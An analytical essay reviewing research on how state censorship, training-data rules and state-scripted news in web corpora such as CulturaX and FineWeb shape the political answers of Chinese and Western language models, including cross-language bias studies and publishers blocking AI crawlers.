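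It is hard to judge how strictly regulators enforce these rules for training data. Developers run the standard's tests themselves, and the authorities then test the model before its release. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase, a company that sells compliance services, that provincial regulators often want better scores than the standard requires, such as a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. But these tests check a model's answers, which is much easier than checking the trillions of words it may have been trained on. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited in the same explainer, argues that companies can use non-compliant data and hide it.

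Developers also have a strong reason to filter their training data lightly, because good Chinese text is scarce. Alibaba has publicly argued for lighter controls on training data and heavier ones on model output. Lin (2025) recommends much the same in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, an article on China's shortage of training data. If companies already work this way, trained refusal probably accounts for more of their models' silence than missing text does.

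### Approved text

The state also supplies text. Article 6 of the 2023 measures calls for public training-data platforms and more high-quality public data. People's Daily Online, the web arm of the Party's main newspaper, has built a corpus of what it calls mainstream values for use in AI. Such a corpus should pass the 5% test easily, and it spares developers much of the work of checking where the text came from.

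Filtering and approved corpora reinforce each other. In the earlier example of 100 favourable documents and 900 critical ones, removing 800 of the critical ones leaves an even split, and then adding 400 official documents raises the favourable share to 83%. Developers rarely disclose how much official text they use.

Not all official data is political. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) covers data for industry, and a model won't learn the Party's view of Taiwan from factory records. A December 2025 draft of the rules on AI companions was more clearly political. The draft would have required datasets to reflect both socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final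 rules kept the requirement on socialist core values but dropped the one on traditional culture.

### Refusals and omissions in fourteen models

The rules give Chinese developers reasons both to filter training text and to train models to refuse. Outsiders mostly see only the answers, so they have to look at how a model fails to answer to tell which was done. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They analysed 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, the official languages of the United Nations.

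Noels and colleagues divided refusals into three types. In an error refusal, the system returns an error message instead of an answer. In a canned refusal, it gives the same reply, word for word, to different questions. They attribute both types to filters outside the model, in which case the model itself may still be able to answer. All other refusals are generated refusals, which the model composes itself and which they attribute to fine-tuning.

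To identify omissions, they had another language model check whether each answer linked the person with certain crimes, or with advancing or harming human rights and the UN's development goals. They counted an omission when one model left out a point that at least 80% of the models mentioned.

Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to a provider's domestic audience, but this is too general. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, fit the conclusion best because they refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but they refused most often in Arabic. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures and instead had a high rate of omission. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most about people from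 the United States and other developed countries. Many of the other models showed no clear pattern tied to their provider's home country.

The evidence on omissions is weaker than the evidence on refusals. In the English answers, the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan also gives shorter answers than most models, so it would leave out more even without censorship. Most of the models are Western, so the consensus is largely Western too.

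A bigger problem in identifying missing text is that ignorance can look like refusal. Mistral, a French model, declined to describe "Clara Petei" on the grounds that it only had data up to 2023. The name was a misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's companion, so there was probably nothing to censor. DeepSeek's reply about the dissident Liu Xiaobo was that it could not answer because it was an assistant created to be "helpful and harmless", which looks much more like a trained refusal.

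Noels and colleagues also excluded the 8.8% of answers that described the wrong person, because they thought developers were unlikely to make a model invent things on purpose. That makes sense in a study of refusals, but a model that has never read about someone may well invent a biography, so those answers are the first place to look for gaps in a corpus.

### Separating censorship from safety

A model can also refuse a political question for reasons unrelated to politics, for instance because the question asks for help with violence. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these refusals from political censorship in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries and half from prompts about subjects sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries.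 They then extracted each prompt's topics and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. Since this question asks for nothing harmful, they counted a refusal to answer it as censorship.

The table gives complete refusals as a percentage of usable answers.

| Model | Original prompt | Topic only |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 |
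| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 |

Most refusals disappear when the model is asked only about the topic, so they had more to do with the request's wording or apparent harm than with its topic. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless treat any refusal in the second column as some form of censorship, and they single out Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek. Llama's 26.7% figure is nearly worthless because it excludes the irrelevant or nonsensical answers, which were about 87% of its answers to the topic-only question. Complete refusals made up only 3.5% of all its answers.

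The DeepSeek model here is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B after further training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It refused completely more often than the original Llama. Chinese filtering of the pretraining corpus can't explain this, because an American company did the pretraining, so the cause must be something in the later training. The two models differ mainly in how firmly they refuse, though. When partial refusals are included, the rates are 18% for the DeepSeek version and 21% for Llama.

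The test by Yadav and colleagues can distinguish political refusal from safety refusal, but it can't distinguish refusal from ignorance because it counts "I don't know" as a complete refusal. The study by Noels and colleagues has the same limitation.

Comparing answers across languages can help distinguish missing text from trained refusal. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models more than a hundred questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between answers in Chinese and answers in English. If a shortage of uncensored Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have done much better in English, where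 critical accounts are plentiful.

That is decent evidence that developers made deliberate choices, but not specifically that they trained the models to refuse. China's standard requires developers to filter training data in every language, so a Chinese company could have removed the English accounts as well. The inaccurate answers are also ambiguous. A model might give one because it learned too little or because it learned to avoid the truth.

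### What R1 1776 can prove

Retraining is a more direct test. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Perplexity could do this because DeepSeek publishes R1's parameters. The retrained model discussed the Tiananmen protests and other subjects that the original had refused to discuss or had answered with the government's position.

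The extra training seems to have changed only the model's willingness to answer, since a model that could suddenly explain what happened in 1989 had presumably read about it before. Similarly, a reader commenting on Bit Wise's explainer reported that DeepSeek's own app began to answer a sensitive question and then deleted the whole answer, which suggests that a filter outside the model removed it.

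But the retraining could have taught the model the facts as well as teaching it to stop refusing. Perplexity's examples included answers, and a model trained on an answer about Tiananmen could repeat it without having learned about the event in pretraining. A cleaner experiment would keep some events out of the examples, or would train the model to stop refusing with examples unrelated to China. If the model then gave correct names and dates for the excluded events, that would be strong evidence that it had learned them before the retraining.

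Even a complete success would not show where the model's knowledge came from. DeepSeek-R1 learned from both English and Chinese text, and the English web has plenty about Tiananmen, so the model could describe the protests correctly even if its corpus contained no Chinese accounts of them. Restored answers can therefore show that the model knew something about the protests, but they can't rule out passive censorship of Chinese text, the kind of loss that the encyclopedia experiment measured.

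Success on Tiananmen is also weak evidence that retraining will work for a local protest that only a few Chinese posts ever mentioned. If censors deleted those posts before any crawler copied them, the model never learned about the protest, and retraining it to answer may just lead it to make something up confidently.

A failed attempt would also be hard to interpret, because the retraining might have been too weak. A model that answers can still have a slant. The gap between scripts on Taiwan's sovereignty persisted in models modified to stop refusing, so refusals may hide a bias without causing it.

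Researchers could test whether the Chinese accounts themselves are missing by running memorisation probes on a Chinese developer's base model, the version before post-training, if the developer has published one. They would give the model the openings of widely copied Chinese-language texts that the mainland censors and of equally common ones that it allows. If the model completed the allowed texts much more often, filtering would be a likely explanation, but trained refusal would not.

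## Chinese state-scripted news in web corpora and commercial models

Official text is easier to look for than missing text, because researchers can collect the originals and search a corpus for copies. Waight and colleagues did this for Chinese news in their six studies, published together in *Nature* in May 2026. Five of the six are about China, where the state's strong control of the media leaves traces that researchers can follow.

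### Scripts and where they turn up

Chinese newspapers print some articles that the central government has written for them. In an earlier paper, *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), Waight, Yuan and colleagues examined about 10 million articles from party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. They identified 530,694, about one in twenty, that newspapers had probably printed because of a central directive. These classifications are predictions, so the collection may include some ordinary news.

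For the *Nature* studies, the researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba reportedly developed the app with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. The researchers call the two combined collections "state-coordinated media". They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, which has 189 million documents in Chinese.

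A search for exact copies would have missed most of what they wanted to find, because a crawled web page usually contains advertisements, menus and other articles as well. So they compared documents by their five-word sequences. If document A has *a* different sequences, document B has *b*, and they share *c*, then (as long as no sequence occurs twice in a document) their cosine similarity is

*c* / √(*a* × *b*).

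Suppose a scripted article contains the sentence "The ministry acted quickly and the bridge is now safe". Its ten words make six five-word sequences, from "The ministry acted quickly and" to "the bridge is now safe". If a web page changes only the final word, to "open", five of the six sequences still match and the similarity is 0.83. If the page instead changes "and" to "so", only the last sequence still matches, because the other five all include the changed word. The similarity drops to 0.17 even though the sentence means the same, so the method detects copying but not paraphrase.

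Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2. A news article and a web page of 300 sequences each reach that threshold if they share 60 sequences, which could be a single copied passage of 64 words. A longer page has to contain more of the article to match, and a page of 7,500 sequences reaches exactly 0.2 if it contains the whole article.

To choose the threshold, they had two research assistants read pairs of documents and judge whether one had copied from the other, or both from a third source. For pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Both percentages rose at higher similarities. So perhaps one in ten matches just above the threshold is a coincidence, an error rate low enough for estimating a rate across millions of pages.

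The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was about the same for pages that mention football or the weather, but much higher for pages that mention political leaders and institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. As with Ruwiki's edits to Wikipedia, the corpus-wide average hides most of the effect.

Most matched pages share only some passages with an official article, and many are jumbles of unrelated content. A match also doesn't show that the page agrees with the government, since a critical essay that quotes a speech at length would match too. However, the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or dictates. When the researchers searched instead for 7.2 million articles by the state news agency Xinhua and the transcripts of the main evening television news, the match rates were higher for every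 keyword, including football and the weather.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), an article the researchers wrote for a general audience in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in the corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares all pages containing copied official passages with pages from Wikipedia's own domain, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia on other sites. Waight and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the same text matching to Wikipedia articles. They found matches in 0.13% of the corpus, which still makes state-coordinated text about 12 times more common.

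### Few of the matches come from state websites

Only 12.2% of the matched pages came from a government domain or from one of 3,383 known Chinese news websites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese pages in CulturaX. The website with the most matched pages had only 4,059. It belongs to the Party's Beijing committee, but the top ten also include sites run by a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

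Waight and colleagues suggest that scripted news enters the corpus by two main routes. Crawlers copy newspapers that have to carry the scripts, and standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each use. They think the second route is more common. Some news outlets outside China also quote the scripted articles.

A developer who filtered training data by blocking every government and news domain on the researchers' lists would still keep nearly 88% of the matched pages. Other researchers have counted state outlets by domain in other corpora, but those counts miss pages like these. Deduplication doesn't help much either, because two pages that share a single passage are far too different to count as near-copies. The matched pages were in CulturaX even though its developers had already deduplicated it.

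### Phrases that commercial models complete

Finding official text in CulturaX doesn't prove that ChatGPT or Claude learned from it, so in the second study the researchers used memorisation probes. Because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that recurs often, the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised if it had seen them at all. They used a regression to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and about as many that were typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one.

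They accepted near-copies. They counted the characters that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's ending into the real one (the edit distance), then divided that number by the length of the longer ending. A phrase counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4, which allows up to seven changes when the longer ending has 20 characters. With a stricter limit of 0.2, about half of the memorised phrases remained.

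The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, and completed the ordinary phrases at similar or lower rates. These percentages don't measure how much state media a model has memorised or how much was in its training data, because the researchers chose common and distinctive phrases.

The researchers tested whether official language is so formulaic that a model could guess the endings, since party slogans tend to come in a fixed order. They looked at how each ten-word opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents. They found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6.5% of the official ones. Many of the ordinary phrases are copyright notices and disclaimers, which hardly vary. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess on average, but the models still completed at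 least as many of them.

A slogan could have reached a model through any of thousands of websites, so the researchers also tried three-sentence passages picked at random from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages, or 0.6%, and Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of them. Some of the 37 are condolence telegrams from Xi Jinping, which are weaker evidence because they follow a template. Others are quite specific, such as a 2015 notice of an interest rate cut that GPT-4 reproduced with the correct new rates. That notice also shows that some scripted news is plain information rather than an argument for the government.

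Together, the probes make it very likely that these companies trained on Chinese state-coordinated media, but can't show that the text changed any answer.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

The ideal experiment would train a large model from scratch several times on different mixtures of text, but that is far too expensive, so Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining. They started with Llama 2 13b, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese text and probably almost no state-coordinated media. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched only by length, after removing pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

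Each copy received up to 64,000 training examples of at most 512 tokens. The researchers then gave the copies and the original the same short round of post-training, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with the original's and picked the more favourable one. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the copy's answer about half the time.

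After 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after all 64,000 examples illustrate the differences.

| Extra training text | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
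| General web pages | Yes, a state with a unitary system led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" |

Other answers are less clear-cut. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on general web pages said they are and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted news also called them fair but listed several problems, while the one trained on scripted news only praised them. A model this small makes many mistakes unrelated to propaganda. The 80% figure also measures only how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

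The experiment is the only one of the six in which the researchers controlled what a model was trained on, so it is the best evidence that official text can cause a slant. Its results are a poor guide to the size of that slant in ChatGPT or Claude, because Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could make up much of its Chinese text. A commercial model has usually been trained on far more, so the same articles would be a smaller share. The official text also came at the end of pretraining, when text influences a model most.

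Waight and colleagues acknowledge both problems and claim only to have demonstrated a plausible mechanism. They repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions, so the result isn't a quirk of Llama 2. But the added text came last in that experiment as well. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect became smaller, which suggests that ordinary post-training can cover up part of what a model picked up earlier. (Poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant text in a corpus before training, deal with some of these weaknesses.)

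The scripted news had the greatest effect on answers in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese and Japanese, then Korean. These last three share some written characters, and therefore some tokens, with Simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed less. This pattern meant the researchers could test commercial models without access to their training data. A model that has learned from a lot of Chinese state media should give answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

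### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether a leader is a dictator or whether an institution is corrupt, once in each language. They translated every answer into the other language so that raters could compare both answers in one language without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, on 191 questions about other countries. The researchers had preregistered the design.

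They then used language models as judges to cover more questions and models. The table shows how often the judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China.

| Model | Chinese prompt more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Correcting the judge's errors with a set of human labels barely changed the results. Answers to Chinese prompts were also often more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

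Like the 80% in the training experiment, these figures are relative, and a model can lean consistently in one direction while rarely producing outright propaganda. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers about China were more favourable than GPT-4o's for 99% of their prompts, in both languages. But *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, which used different and often less political questions, labelled only 1 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 English answers as Chinese propaganda, and 2 of 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

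The questions researchers write may also differ from the ones people ask. The fifth study drew on WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Waight and colleagues estimate that about 1.7% of its Chinese conversations open with a question or task about Chinese politics. In a hand-checked sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a text for work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. One user asked why Chongqing is the safest city in China.

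The researchers repeated the comparison with 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. Every model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese. Real users therefore probably encounter the gap, although politics is a small part of their chatbot use. Requests for essays may matter more than direct questions, because a student who hands in a slanted essay passes the slant on to someone who never used the chatbot.

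### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should appear in other countries too. The sixth study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. This excludes languages like Arabic, which many states share. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

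In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

This is a correlation across 37 countries, only ten of which are in the two lowest categories of the index. Other things could vary with press freedom; for example, models may be worse at Turkmen or Tajik than at Swedish, and give blander answers. To rule out general blandness, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the languages, and the pattern mostly disappeared. The check is strong but imperfect, because answers in the languages of less free countries were also somewhat more favorable to China.

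The result held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese. This makes it less likely that the pattern came from English-language writers being unusually hard on authoritarian governments.

The index is a rough measure of state control. It includes the safety of journalists and the economics of the press, so a country can score badly even if its government doesn't write the news. The researchers repeated the analysis with five other measures from the Varieties of Democracy project and got similar results. The relationship was weakest for a government's technical capacity to block websites. They had expected this, since a country like Haiti has little capacity to censor but doesn't have a very free press either. Differences were much smaller for questions about leaders than for questions about institutions, especially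 with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

The checks can't rule out that people in these countries write more favourably about their governments, or that official websites make up more of a small language's web even without censorship. Nobody has searched the training corpora in these 37 languages for state text, as the researchers did for Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, which should make that search much easier.

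A side study on vaccines offers some support from outside politics. Health ministries have a near-monopoly on official vaccination schedules, and they repeat them in standard wording. Waight and colleagues asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age a child should receive each dose. The models often gave the American schedule, even for countries that recommend something else. Among those countries, a model was more likely to give the country's own schedule if few people elsewhere speak the language. So an institution that dominates the text in a language can influence answers in that language without being a censor.

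### The replications on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it was published, the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. So the researchers repeated the memorisation probes, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the cross-country study with newer models, and put the results on a companion website. In Good Authority, they report that the findings held. With GPT-5.5, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, answers in a country's own language again favoured those in power more where the media were less free. The chart of the GPT-5.5 results shows 38 countries because it includes China as a reference point.

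The replication's methods differ slightly from the original study's, so it is risky to compare the size of the effect between old and new models. According to the site's *Cross-National Audit* page, the replication leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study counted refusals like any other answer. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result covers only the two thirds it answered, which may well be the less sensitive ones.

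For the memorisation probes, the researchers tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Max. According to the *Memorization Evidence* page, they had to change the instructions because some models, Gemini in particular, commented on the phrase in English instead of continuing it. They also allowed longer replies. Any difference from GPT-4's completion rate could therefore come from the new prompt.

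The replications show that the gap was not just a flaw of early chatbots that better training would remove, but they provide less evidence about its cause. The paper doesn't list the training experiment among the studies repeated on the newest models, and outsiders can't run it on a closed model like GPT-5.5.

### State text, public opinion or missing criticism

Even if the gap between languages is real and comes from training data, it has three possible explanations. Chinese text may be more favourable to the government because the state wrote some of it, because many Chinese people sincerely approve of their government, or because censors removed the criticism.

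Waight and colleagues see their main task as separating state influence from the general sentiment of Chinese text. Their best evidence is the training experiment, in which scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects. Both came from state-controlled newspapers, so this comparison shows that scripts add to the effect of ordinary controlled news, but it doesn't compare state text with free opinion. The general web pages don't provide that comparison either, because the researchers matched them only for length. Chinese CulturaX has many pages about computing, sport and travel, and one of its largest sources is a website for hair styling services, so a model trained on a random sample gets much less political text of any kind. A better comparison would use political writing in Chinese by people outside the government's control.

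The general web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government even after the researchers had removed everything that resembled their two collections. This could be due to sincere opinion or to state text that the matching missed. The absence of critical posts, which censors had deleted before the crawl, would have the same effect.

The audits of commercial models can't separate added text from missing criticism, because both would produce the same answers, as in the comparison of the two Chinese scripts. The researchers describe the cause in both ways. In the *Nature* paper they emphasise state-coordinated text and name censorship as its counterpart. In Good Authority they explain the cross-country pattern by saying that places like Turkmenistan and Vietnam produce training data with less criticism of the regime, which is closer to passive censorship. Their evidence for added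 text is much more direct, since they found it in a corpus, showed that commercial models had memorised some of it, and changed a model's answers by adding more to its training data. They have no equivalent evidence for missing text. But that reflects what researchers can measure. Missing criticism could easily be the larger cause, in which case removing every scripted article from a corpus might barely narrow the gap between answers in Chinese and English.

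Waight and colleagues reply to such objections that each study has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but that state control of the media explains all six results best. Public opinion, for example, could explain why answers are more favourable in Chinese, but not why commercial models complete phrases from government scripts. This is a convincing argument that state media control has some influence on these models, but it doesn't show how large that influence is, and Waight and colleagues don't offer an estimate.

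### Influence that nobody planned

Waight and colleagues report no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to change models' output, and they consider the influence so far unintentional. Many of the scripted articles are older than any chatbot. The scripted news is therefore a case of active flooding but not of LLM grooming.

The researchers are more worried about what governments may do next. A chatbot separates a claim from its source, so a reader who would distrust the *People's Daily* may accept the same sentence from ChatGPT. The researchers call this laundering, and once governments know it works, they have a reason to do it on purpose. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, goes further and tells readers to expect their chatbots to parrot propaganda. That is too strong for most questions, because only a small part of the corpus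 matches official text and much of the evidence consists of relative comparisons on political questions.

The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few people elsewhere use and that is underrepresented in training data. China's government easily meets the first two conditions, but Chinese is a very widely used language with many writers abroad, so it is far from the best example of the third.

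## State outlets and departing publishers in FineWeb, language by language

Testing how one government can shape the text in a small language requires figures for many languages, and the easiest way to get them is to count pages from known state outlets. Li, Haider and colleagues did this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, extracted from the public training corpora FineWeb (for English) and FineWeb-2 (for all other languages).

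Li and colleagues took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, the project that published the *2025 State Media Study* (2025) and rates state and public media worldwide on seven levels of independence. They reduced the seven levels to two, "controlled" for outlets that the state runs or has captured and "independent" for the rest, including public broadcasters like the BBC. To find the outlets' web addresses, they used a language model and checked its suggestions by hand, which left 1,183 addresses in 173 countries. They then collected the pages on those domains, dropping countries and languages with very few pages.

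An article counts again each time a new crawl picks it up, because FineWeb removes near-copies only within a crawl. The 79 million English articles have 21 million different web addresses. The labels describe outlets, not individual articles. For example, one sample entry from South Africa, whose state media all count as controlled, announces an Afrobeats singer's new album.

### Why small languages have high shares

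The table shows, for ten languages in FineWeb-2, how much of the text comes from state media and how much of that comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages in corpus | State media | Controlled part of state media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
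| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Hungarian | 49.9 million | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur share comes to about 30,000 pages. A newsroom that publishes twenty articles a day produces that many in roughly four years, without a campaign or any thought of language models. In Chinese, 30,000 pages would be 0.005% of the corpus, and state outlets would need about 137 million pages to reach 17.8%.

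A high share is not evidence of propaganda. Norwegian Nynorsk has almost the same share as Belarusian, and all of it comes from independent outlets. Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%) are similar. Public broadcasters often serve small languages that commercial publishers neglect. Where the share is high, a model's knowledge of current events in that language may depend heavily on one or two organisations, whether or not they are independent.

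Censorship can also raise state outlets' share by keeping other people's pages out of the corpus. That could well have happened in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian, but we can't tell from page counts whether a language has few writers or its writers are afraid to publish.

Of the Uyghur pages, 58.5% come from outlets labelled as controlled and the other 41.5% from outlets with no label. None come from outlets labelled as independent. In Belarusian, 1.6% of pages come from independent outlets and 38.5% from unlabelled ones.

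We also can't tell from the figures which state is responsible, because Li and colleagues list pages by language and by country, but not by both together. They label the whole US Agency for Global Media as controlled, and that agency funds Radio Free Asia, which has a Uyghur service. Some of the "controlled" Uyghur pages may therefore be American-funded reporting that the Chinese government would like to suppress. Working out which way these pages would push a model requires separating the American-funded pages from the Chinese state ones.

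### The rise from 39% to 93%

The paper's headline finding is that, among English state-media pages in FineWeb, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media as a whole made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. As a share of all English pages, controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% in 2013 to about 0.18% in 2025.

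| Crawl | Controlled outlets, share of all English pages | Independent outlets, share of all English pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | about 0.4% | about 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets had a slightly larger share of English pages in 2025 than in 2013, but less than half their 2017 share. Independent outlets lost about 95% of their share.

The controlled share rose in 2016 because the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. Li and colleagues attribute the later rise to publishers opting out of web crawlers, since the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the number of controlled pages changed much less.

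A small number of publishers may be behind this. In the paper's country figures, outlets in Australia, Britain, the United States, Canada and Ireland together account for more than four fifths of the independent English pages. A few broadcasters could shift the whole series by changing their robots.txt files.

Li and colleagues apply State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to articles from every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled. Its *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) bases the current rating on reported interference in the editorial decisions of Voice of America, one of the agency's federal broadcasters. State Media Monitor also says that Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the agency funds but doesn't run, need separate assessments. In WorldStateMedia, all three broadcasters have the same label,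 which applies even to a Voice of America article from 2015.

The American government is the largest source of "controlled" pages in English, with about 9.2 million, ahead of Russia with 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%, so the relabelling changes the level considerably but the trend only slightly.

Few developers train on a single recent crawl. Common Crawl doesn't edit old crawls, so they still contain the BBC's pages from 2015. Across all the crawls from 2013 to 2025, a little under 60% of the English state-media pages come from controlled outlets. The imbalance is much worse for recent events. A model can learn about the 2014 annexation of Crimea from plenty of independent broadcasters, but it has far fewer of their pages about an event in 2025.

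### Publishers who leave

These articles are absent because their publishers withheld them from crawlers, mostly for commercial reasons, and not because of censorship. Nobody deleted them or threatened their authors, and people can still read them. The Decoder's *The open web hasn't given in to chatbots yet* reports that the BBC blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl to protect copyrighted material. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes an executive at The Telegraph who complains that there is "almost no value exchange", because chatbots send publishers so few readers. A state outlet that exists to spread a message has much less reason to object to being crawled.

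Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 4.8% of the reputable news sites they examined disallowed Common Crawl's CCBot in September 2023, 32.8% by January 2024, and 48.3% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share never exceeded about 3%. The controlled share of English state media in FineWeb jumped from 70% to 81% between the crawls of late 2023 and early 2024, just after the steepest rise in blocking, so the timing is consistent with blocking as a cause. A second jump, from 85% to 91% in early 2025, did not follow a similar rise in blocking, so it may come from a few large outlets.

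Whether a news site blocks AI crawlers varies with its country and the type of outlet. Fletcher's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (2024) found that 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI by the end of 2023, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers were more likely to block than broadcasters. Tobitt reports that by January 2026, 79% of almost a hundred leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. According to Search Engine Journal, CCBot was the most frequently blocked training crawler in the same survey, at 75%.

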